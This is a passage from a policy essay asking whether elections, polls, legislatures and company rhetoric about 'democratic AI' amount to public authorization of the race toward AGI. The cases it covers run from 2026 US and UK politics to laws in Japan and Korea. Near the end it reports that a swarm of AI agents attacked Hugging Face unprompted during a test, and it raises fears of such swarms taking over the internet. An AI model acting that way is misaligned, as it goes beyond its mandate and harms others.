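The numbers are much lower when people have to choose one issue. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Cato cites a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month in which less than 1 percent called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup ranking of 11 issues, the subject came tenth, ahead of only climate change.

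*Reason*, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, nonetheless argues that they mattered a great deal. Hardly anybody would have named them as a top issue in 2024, so 3 percent was a large increase. Voters also feared that data centers would raise their electricity prices, so polls recorded some of the anger as concern about the cost of living. The magazine admits that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, but suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats with less to gain from the issue.

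*Talking Points Memo* reported some support for this view. People who opposed local data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But the connection could run the other way. People who were already unhappy with Trump may have turned against data centers because he kept praising them, as the POLITICO poll suggests some people do. Many Republicans also disliked data centers but still voted Republican.

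Observers disagreed about what the election as a whole was about. Aidan Yao, an investment analyst, told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. CBS News (2026), in its main analysis of the exit poll, called it "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and emphasized the economy, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran. CBS has the better evidence, since voters ranked those concerns far above AI. The AI issue probably helped some Democrats in places with a lot of construction, but there is little sign that it decided who controls Congress.

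### One standard for both elections

People who say that Trump's victory in 2024 didn't authorize AGI can't consistently say that his party's defeat in 2026 prohibited it. AGI didn't decide control of Congress, most candidates' positions on AI were about data centers or jobs, and voters were choosing between parties that disagreed about dozens of other issues.

The Texas governor's race shows the problem. Republican Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development," but as the backlash grew he announced a halt to new data center permits. Gina Hinojosa attacked the halt as one "in name only" and beat him. By November both candidates were promising to restrict data centers, so Texans who wanted more data centers had no major candidate to vote for. Voters who wanted America to slow down had been in the same position in 2024. Hinojosa's win therefore no more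 shows unanimous agreement with stopping than the 2024 result shows agreement with racing.

The same standard allows some smaller claims. Trump could fairly claim support for repealing Biden's AI order. Hinojosa has a stronger claim to support for a data center moratorium, because she made data centers central to her campaign.

A few winners went further. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers but also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. His victory is about as close as the midterms came to a vote on slowing AI. But it was one district out of 435, and his voters may have cared much more about the data centers than the pause. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in the same state, has proposed banning superintelligence. Both have good reason to press for a vote in Congress.

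Far more people were thinking about AI in 2026 than in 2024, and the 2026 opinion polls gave much more detailed evidence of their views. The midterms are therefore a better guide to public opinion on AI than the 2024 election, but they still weren't a decision about AGI.

### What a poll can settle

If a poll found that two-thirds of the public thought AI development was moving too fast, the government could no longer claim that its promotion of the AI race reflected public support. But AI companies would not have to stop, because poll results aren't binding.

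Polls on AI work similarly. Someone who infers the public's approval from a president's speeches, or from people's silence, is guessing, and a good poll can check the guess. If silence creates a presumption of consent, as Davis argues, a 64 percent majority that thinks AI is developing too fast is good evidence against that presumption. A defender of the race can no longer assume that those people approve, though the poll doesn't prove that they reject AGI.

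Even clear poll results can't replace the missing legislative decision. A person who tells AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast doesn't have to say how much slower it should go, who should enforce the limit or what to do if China ignores it. Legislators have to settle those details before they can pass a law, and they have to defend the result to voters, who can remove them from office.

Opinion can also change much faster than a law should. *Reason* describes data centers as practically a non-issue in 2025, and a year later voters were banning them. If an AI system cured a common cancer next spring, the majority for slowing down might disappear within weeks. Developers could then reasonably ask Congress to consider their public support, but they couldn't claim that the public had given them permission, for the same reason that their critics can't claim today that it has told them to stop.

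## How parliamentary and presidential systems approve AI strategies

An American president can promote AI against the wishes of Congress and stay in office, but a British prime minister who loses the support of the House of Commons, Parliament's elected chamber, has to resign or call an election. The argument for implied endorsement may therefore be stronger in Britain than in the United States, since the Commons could dismiss the government that promotes AI and has chosen not to.

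### What a legislature's confidence covers

Voters in a parliamentary system elect the legislature, and a government stays in office only while it has the legislature's confidence. On 28 March 1979 Britain's House of Commons voted no confidence in James Callaghan's government by 311 to 310, and he called an election, which he lost.

In a presidential system, voters choose the president separately from the legislature, usually for a fixed term, and legislators can't dismiss the president over policy alone. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea never had a majority in the National Assembly. When he declared martial law in December 2024, members voted 190 to 0 to end it. But removing him took a two-thirds vote to impeach and then, the following April, a ruling by the Constitutional Court.

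A British government must keep the confidence of the House of Commons, which gives its AI policy a continuing support that an American executive order lacks. But that support is very general, because it covers taxes, hospitals and defense as well as AI. A Labour member who objects only to the AI policy would have to bring down her own party's government to stop it, and might lose her seat in the election that followed. Of the four tests for a spending vote, confidence meets the test of notice but fails the test of separable choice, and it leaves her little freedom to vote no.

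Votes on spending are no more specific. Congress regularly rewrites a president's budget, but the Commons has not refused a government spending request since 1919.

### The British plan and the missing bill

In July 2024, soon after Labour won the general election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a national AI plan, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The government published the plan in January 2025 and accepted most of it. Society for Computers & Law's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) lists a promise to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

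A minister laid the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) before Parliament, which doesn't require a vote. The words "Presented to Parliament" on its title page mean only this, though they could be mistaken for parliamentary approval. Kyle's Commons statement on the plan, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, opened with a claim to a mandate: "This Government were elected on a programme of change."

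Labour had a better claim to a mandate on AI than Trump did. Its 2024 manifesto promised to support the AI industry and remove planning obstacles to data centers. It also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). Anyone who cites the manifesto as approval of the AI race also has to cite this promise to restrain the companies that are racing.

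The government has mostly kept the first promise, which it could do largely with money and ministers' existing powers. The second needs an Act of Parliament. Ministers mentioned legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, but a year later they hadn't even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. That month, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

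In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which he defined by its effects. The ban would cover a system able to seriously damage national security by getting around or disabling the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two chambers asked Burnham to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills introduced by individual members rarely become law without the government's help.

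On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the prohibitions the committee wants in the bill, including one on developing very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that might evade human control. A cross-party parliamentary committee therefore opposes the development that the government's promotion of AI supposedly endorses.

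Calling this Parliament's view would be an exaggeration, because the committee has at most 12 members and can only make recommendations. The ban was also a small part of a report mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. The report's press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

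In November the Commons business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill that would let a regulator pause dangerous training. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee thought ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide how much risk society accepts. On this view, a government with the legislature's confidence may set the limit itself and needs a statute mainly to enforce it. Critics who want an explicit vote on superintelligence would presumably also want Parliament to set the limit.

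MPs debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they can't vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber was on 19 November 2026, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

Eleven days later Burnham told a committee of senior members that AI was nearing a tipping point. He read them a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He announced a new cabinet committee and plans for an international "Manchester Compact"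 on AI safety, but no bill to bind frontier developers.

The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's determination to win the AI race. Each leader, however, was setting his country's position on frontier AI without asking legislators to vote on it.

### What a manifesto promise is worth

After the 1945 election, Labour had a large majority in the Commons but very few members in the unelected House of Lords. Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservatives in the Lords and later became Lord Salisbury, accepted that peers shouldn't block policies that Labour had put to the voters. Under what became known as the Salisbury convention, the Lords don't vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise, and they don't wreck it with amendments.

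The Salisbury convention is probably the closest the British constitution comes to recognizing a mandate for a particular policy. It settles when the House of Lords should give way to the House of Commons, using a written manifesto promise as a convenient test. The test doesn't depend on whether voters read the manifesto, so Dahl's doubts about mandates apply less to it.

Under the Salisbury convention, the House of Lords does not block bills that the governing party promised in its manifesto. Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI developers, so a government bill introducing them would have a strong claim to the convention's protection. A bill permitting companies to build superintelligence would have no such claim, because Labour never promised one. The convention did not apply to the government's AI plan because the Lords had no vote on it.

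The convention doesn't make a government keep its promises, and neither do the courts. In 2008 the businessman Stuart Wheeler asked the High Court to order a referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, because Labour had promised one on an earlier, similar treaty. The judges refused and treated the promise as a matter for politics.

### When even a referendum was not enough

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.9 to 48.1 percent. Ministers planned to give the EU formal notice using the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the monarch's name, including making and ending treaties. Gina Miller, an investment manager, argued that ministers needed Parliament's permission first.

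The Supreme Court agreed with Gina Miller by eight to three in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017). Parliament had brought EU law into British law with a 1972 statute, and leaving the EU would remove rights that people had under it. Ministers can't use the prerogative to remove such rights. The referendum had great political force, but it gave ministers no new legal power, because Parliament had passed the law to hold it without saying what would follow from the result.

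Under *Miller*, 17.4 million votes for a specific proposal didn't authorize ministers to take away people's statutory rights, so a policy paper written by ministers certainly can't. But *Miller* doesn't show that the AI plan was unlawful, because publishing a plan and buying computers don't take away anyone's rights. It also doesn't require a private company to get an Act of Parliament before training a model.

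The ruling matters more for Burnham's compact. Ministers can sign an international agreement to keep AI under human control, but signing doesn't change British law. If the agreement required developers to stop certain training runs, the government would generally need an Act of Parliament to make London-based Google DeepMind comply.

The vote that followed *Miller* also shows that an explicit decision can be less free than it looks. Most members of the Commons had wanted to stay in the EU, but many felt bound by the referendum, and the bill to give notice passed by 494 to 122. The vote gave ministers clear legal authority, but their evidence of what the public wanted came from the referendum.

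### Japan and South Korea put AI promotion to a vote

In 2025, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law to promote AI. The lower house approved it on 24 April, according to Baker McKenzie, and the upper house on 28 May. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025) reports that the main opposition party and others joined the ruling bloc in voting for it in the upper house.

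The AI law passed by Japan's Diet describes AI technologies as "fundamental technologies for the development of Japan's economy and society", as quoted in IAPP's *Japan passes innovation-focused AI governance bill*. It set up a headquarters of the whole cabinet, under the prime minister, to write a basic plan for AI research and use. The government can make businesses cooperate with investigations into misuse, but the law contains no penalties, according to Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025). White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the executive later approved the plan, so the Diet voted for the aim and for having a plan, but not on the plan's contents.

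In July 2026 the Diet made a narrower decision that affected citizens more directly. It loosened the rules on using personal data to develop AI and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*. Legislators voted openly to change people's legal protections for the sake of AI development, a kind of change that only Parliament can make in Britain under *Miller*.

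South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 to 1, with three abstentions. Its stated purposes include protecting people's rights and dignity, improving their quality of life and making the country more competitive. The Act requires the science ministry to write a basic plan every three years and writes into law a national AI committee that Yoon had created by decree. It also requires companies to assess and manage the risks of models trained with computing above a certain threshold, which the government later set at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

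The Japanese and Korean laws do much better on the four tests than anything Congress has passed on AI. Each was a separate bill about AI, so members could reject it without also rejecting a defense bill or a tax cut. A Japanese or Korean official can fairly say that the nation's elected representatives chose to promote AI. An American official making the same claim has to rely on a few lines in a defense bill.

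Neither law appears to mention AGI or superintelligence. Their definitions of AI are broad enough to include both, but so is the American one. The Korean law comes closer to addressing frontier AI because it imposes a duty to manage risk above a computing threshold, but that duty doesn't approve a goal. The Assembly also voted on the AI bill during a constitutional crisis, 12 days after it impeached Yoon and a day before it impeached the acting president, so few Koreans are likely to have followed the bill.

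### Who approved Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is neither a parliamentary nor a presidential system. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. The Commission gave more detail that April in its *AI Continent Action Plan*, where it wrote that it expected the next wave of frontier models to move toward AGI. The White House did not make this prediction in its own plan.

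The gigafactories needed a change to an EU regulation on supercomputing, which ministers from the member states adopted in the Council of the EU in January 2026. The treaty article they used required them to consult the European Parliament but not to follow its opinion. So elected governments, most of which had the confidence of their own parliaments, approved the gigafactories, and the only directly elected EU body had no veto.

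The Council's vote is good evidence that European governments wanted the computing centers. The Commission's remark about AGI is some evidence that someone in authority had thought about where this might lead. But the ministers were adopting rules for building and running the centers, and a minister could want the centers for medical research or to depend less on American companies.

### Whether the system predicts a vote

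One might expect a government that depends on its legislature to consult it more. The record so far doesn't support this.

| System | Country or union | Executive's plan | Law promoting AI, and the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | None |
| Parliamentary | Japan | Basic plan, made under the 2025 law | AI Promotion Act, May 2025: majority vote, with the main opposition party in favor |
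| Presidential | United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | National AI Initiative Act of 2020: part of a defense bill, passed over a veto |
| Presidential | South Korea | Basic plan every three years, made under the 2024 law | AI Basic Act, December 2024: 260 to 1 |
| Neither | European Union | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Gigafactory regulation, January 2026: adopted by member governments |

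Both presidential countries have a law promoting AI, but only one of the two parliamentary countries does. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that legislatures can vote on promoting AI under a presidential system and don't always do so under a parliamentary one.

Legal habit probably explains more than whether a system is parliamentary or presidential. Japan and South Korea often begin a new area of policy with a framework law that states aims, creates a committee and orders the government to write a plan. Both have done this for science and space. British governments usually publish a paper and legislate only when they need a power they lack. Promoting AI mostly takes money and planning decisions, while imposing binding rules on frontier developers requires an Act. This may be why a British government found it much easier to keep its promise to promote AI than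 its promise to regulate those developers.

A president may also have more reason than a prime minister to want a statute, since a successor from another party can cancel an order in a day. A British government with a safe majority gains less from putting its plan into law, because the next government could repeal the law with its own majority.

### Whether a disciplined vote adds anything

Suppose Burnham asked the Commons to approve the AI plan. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024 with about a third of the vote, and party managers expect its MPs to vote with the government. A skeptic can say that the result would only reflect what the cabinet already thought, so Britain loses nothing by skipping the vote.

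This objection is fair against a single vote on a vague motion, but less persuasive against a bill, because ministers have to write down what they want, defend it clause by clause and face amendments in two chambers. In a bill on superintelligence, they would have to define the term, specify who may build it and name someone to enforce the limits. They did not have to do any of this for the AI plan. Each member's vote on the bill would also be on the record at the next election.

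Party discipline is also weaker than the seat numbers suggest. In June 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs threatened to block their own government's cuts to disability benefits, and ministers dropped the main cuts to get the bill through. Nor can discipline explain the votes in Japan and South Korea. Japan's governing coalition had lost its lower-house majority the previous autumn and needed opposition votes there, and the opposition controlled South Korea's Assembly.

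British parties can also let their MPs vote freely. In November 2024 the Commons voted 330 to 275 to advance a backbencher's bill on assisted dying, while the government stayed neutral. MPs from the same party voted on both sides after hearing from doctors, disabled people and their own constituents. If Burnham let Labour MPs vote freely on Sobel's bill, their votes would show what each of them thought about banning superintelligence.

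## How AI companies use government backing and the phrase "democratic AI"

No legislature is known to have held a free vote on superintelligence, yet companies that hope to build it often describe their work as democratic. OpenAI has promoted "democratic AI" since 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. Readers could easily take this language to mean that the people of a democracy chose the technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be 'democratic'?* (2025) reported that the meaning of "democratic AI" was not yet clear when OpenAI began offering it to other countries in May 2025.

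It has at least four possible meanings:

1. Built in a democracy: the developer works in a country with an elected government.
2. Reflecting liberal values: people can use the AI freely, and governments don't use it to control them.
3. Widely available: ordinary people can get it and share in its benefits.
4. Subject to public decision: voters or their representatives decide whether companies may build it, and on what conditions.

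AI can be democratic in one of these senses but not the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its R1 model, so it is more widely available than most of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't call R1 democratic. An American company could build a superintelligence with admirable values and offer it to everyone for free without anyone having voted for it.

### What OpenAI means by the phrase

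In a July 2024 Washington Post article about who would control AI, Sam Altman described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and open access to it, and in the other, authoritarian governments use AI to entrench their power. He wrote that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*).

Altman used "democratic" to mean built in a democracy and widely available. Being built in a democracy is enough to support most of what he asked for, such as better security at AI companies and more data centers and power plants. But it can't support his claim that there were only two options. Countries might agree to stop short of AGI, for example, or Americans might decide to build only specialized systems. A public decision would settle whether to rule those options out, but Altman gave the responsibility for choosing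 to "the nations and technologists who have a lead".

He came closest to claiming authorization when he wrote that "our political system has empowered" American companies to innovate and build. He was right if he meant that the law leaves them free to do so, but letting people start companies doesn't mean approving everything they make.

Altman is also familiar with the fourth meaning, since The New Atlantis quotes him describing a future in which "society as a whole" decides what AI should do. In an interview about the 2024 article, he said the next president would have to make "some very substantial decisions" about introducing AI to the world (Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024)). But GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

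OpenAI gave a fuller definition of "democratic AI" in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company's head of global affairs listed three democratic principles (Lehane, 2025): a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow common-sense safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to control citizens or threaten other countries. These are liberal values, and a place can have most of them without elections. British Hong Kong had free markets and broad personal freedoms for decades under governors appointed by London.

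Lehane opened his submission by quoting Trump's January order on AI dominance. The order doesn't mention AGI, but Lehane wrote in his first paragraph that the American AI sector was approaching it. A reader could conclude that Trump had made AGI national policy.

Lehane also asked the federal government to give AI companies relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies that volunteered to work with federal agencies would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. Defending this request as democratic requires the fourth meaning of the word, because the request would override decisions by elected legislatures. Appealing to a free market or to freedom for developers doesn't establish who should make the rules. To his credit, Lehane noted that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, which would be a public decision.

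### Selling democratic AI abroad

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, aiming for ten projects in its first phase (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered to help governments build data centers, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and set up funds for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that growth abroad would counter China's influence and also help OpenAI's huge investments pay off.

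OpenAI repeated its liberal definition and added that working closely with the U.S. government was the best way to advance democratic AI. This is true only if the government itself respects the values in that definition. Hendrix (2025) questioned this in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*, at a time when he believed democracy was faltering in the United States.

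The first partner OpenAI announced was the United Arab Emirates, where hereditary rulers govern and political parties are illegal. In a paper on security, OpenAI used the phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI", which fits the Emirati project if it refers only to the models' origin. The project is harder to reconcile with preventing governments from using AI to amass control. OpenAI could answer that the Emirates would otherwise buy Chinese systems and that American suppliers can attach conditions, which may justify the deal but doesn't make it democratic.

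OpenAI mentioned public decision-making in one sentence of the launch announcement, saying it was excited to collaborate on "future directions for global democratic input". It didn't say who would give this input or whether the company would have to follow it.

### What Amodei means by leadership

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues in more detail that democracies should lead. He asks readers to imagine a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to designing weapons, and so on. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and less democratic countries could join later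 if they met its standards.

This combines the first two meanings, but Amodei wants more public control than OpenAI's definition requires. He proposed a law requiring independent testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model's release. He also described public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should".

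Accountability requires both concern and someone with the power to make the company change course. Amodei's proposed law would give officials that power over releases, but the company would still decide whether to train the model. His conclusion that democracies should build powerful AI first therefore doesn't rest on any public decision to build it.

### Why it matters who leads

Altman and Amodei are right that people in free countries should care who leads in AI. If a dictatorship used AI to gain lasting military superiority, people elsewhere might lose the power to decide anything important, including what to do about AI. When an American company builds a powerful system, Congress can regulate it, reporters can investigate it, and employees can resign and say why. AI may have to be built in a democracy for the public to have a say over it, though building it there doesn't guarantee that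 they will. So someone who wants Congress to vote on superintelligence has good reason to hope that China doesn't build it first.

Companies can also fairly say that they cannot hold a national vote, so a company that wants the public's guidance has to go to the government. When it shows officials its plans, they at least get a chance to object, and few critics would prefer that OpenAI build AGI in secret.

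This is a good defense of building AI in a democracy and talking to its government, but it depends on the public still being able to refuse. Lehane's proposal to exempt companies from some state laws would have removed one way to refuse, while Amodei's proposal to let officials block a release would add one. The defense also doesn't work for a system that escapes everyone's control, since people would lose their choices wherever the developer was based.

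### Helping to write your own endorsement

Critics object that companies lobby the government to promote AI, then cite that promotion as a sign of public support. Suppose the woman digging the basement drafts an article praising her project for the committee's newsletter, then shows the published article to her neighbors as proof that the building's residents support her. The committee did choose to publish it, but it is weaker evidence of support than an article the committee wrote unprompted.

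The committee's praise is weaker evidence that residents approve of a project the more easily its owner could have gotten that praise without their approval. Suppose the neighbors start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that most residents approve. If the committee praises 90 percent of popular projects and 30 percent of unpopular ones, its praise raises that chance to 75 percent. If a persuasive owner can get 80 percent of unpopular projects praised, the same praise raises it only to 53 percent.

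OpenAI's dealings with the White House partly fit this objection. In March 2025 Lehane quoted Trump's order and asked for faster permits, more federal use of AI and help with exports. He told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible" (Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). The Action Plan that July included versions of all three requests. In October OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that it was pleased that the plan recognized how critical AI was to the national interest, and recommended further steps.

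Trump had made AI dominance federal policy before OpenAI sent the White House its submission, so the policy didn't originate with the company's request. The White House also heard from many others, including civil-liberties advocates, news publishers and university researchers, according to Just Security. OpenAI didn't get everything it wanted, either. Lehane had proposed keeping and revising Biden's three-tier system for exporting AI chips, but the administration scrapped it two months later. Congress also refused to override state AI laws.

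The second half of the objection is weaker in OpenAI's case. In its October letter, the company cited the plan as recognition of a national interest and didn't claim that voters had approved of AGI. Readers of the letter could still conclude that they had, especially after a year of hearing about "democratic AI".

Lobbying also doesn't remove whatever authority an official act has. If Congress passed a law on superintelligence after heavy lobbying, the law would be as binding as any other, and voters would know which members to blame. But the lobbying would make the law weaker evidence of what the public wants.

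### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic spent about as much in 2025. People in the industry put far more money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules over state regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump.

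In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead the group. The donation suggests that AI companies disagree about regulation, but Anthropic is still a developer spending money to influence who will regulate developers.

The content of the advertising matters as much as the amount. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. One ad from its network attacked his earlier work at the data company Palantir, linking him to immigration enforcement. A voter who turned against Bores because of that ad would have been voting on immigration, so a company couldn't honestly cite that vote as support for its AI policy.

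Companies have also used the race with China to argue for very different policies. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane cited it to support overriding state laws, building power lines, speeding up security clearances and letting developers train models on copyrighted work. On copyright, he warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones lost their legal protection, "the race for AI is effectively over". That June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) made a similar pitch to Europeans, warning about China's "autocratic version of AI". The competition may be real, but if companies use it to justify every request, officials can't use it to tell which requests are good for the public.

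### When developers asked to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

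Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, but stressed that pacing didn't mean stopping (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*).

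Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman had made a similar argument in 2024, when he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world. In a post on 14 September, Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and said that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

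Defenders of the race can cite this exchange as some evidence of democratic endorsement. Trump's earlier approval of AI was general, but this time people in the industry had publicly asked for a slower pace and an elected president said no, which is much clearer than silence. Still, one official made the decision in two days, and most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump also refused to make the companies slow down without ordering them to keep going, and two weeks later he signed an accord in which they promised more checks.

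### What remains of the appeal to government backing

After September, a developer that thinks the pace of AI development is dangerous can't justify keeping it up by saying that the government wants speed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier". He said that if they thought superintelligence was too dangerous, the easiest way not to build it was to agree not to.

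Amodei and Altman can reasonably answer that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and that competitors who agree to limit their work risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, so Trump's refusal does make slowing down harder. But this answer explains the companies' behavior by competition and doesn't depend on the public's approval.

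Companies also can't defer to the government only when they agree with it. If Trump's support for AI dominance is enough to decide that they should race, his rejection of a slowdown should also be decisive, and Amodei was wrong to keep pressing for one. But developers may surely question the president's judgment about the danger, so critics may question his judgment about the race. A consistent developer would treat the president's view as one official's policy and take the question to Congress.

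Asking for limits doesn't give companies the authority to set them, either. In the name of Amodei's second step, "Democratic Coordination", the word "democratic" describes the countries where the companies work. An agreement among their executives on how fast to proceed would be a private decision, even if regulators allowed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The investor Michael Burry called the proposals self-serving, because a slowdown would protect the leaders from competitors who were catching up.

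The circularity objection also applies when AI companies ask for restraint. If Congress adopted Anthropic's preferred rules after Anthropic had lobbied for them and funded sympathetic candidates, the company could cite those rules as public approval of how it builds AI. The public should be as wary of government praise for a company's caution as of praise for its speed, if the company helped shape both.

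Critics of the companies should also be careful about claiming a public mandate. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal who wants an indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI, told The Indian Express that there was now "much more of a public mandate" for action, but neither the polls nor the midterms gave anyone a mandate for a moratorium.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an outline for legislation. It would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models, and might make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Amodei presents these rules as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws, which conflicts with what OpenAI requested in 2025.

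If Congress passed such a law, it would publicly set the terms on which companies may train frontier models, which no earlier version of "democratic AI" required. Amodei still opposes a full pause. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely but would stop "if we ever came to believe differently". For now, Anthropic makes that judgment itself. It says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.
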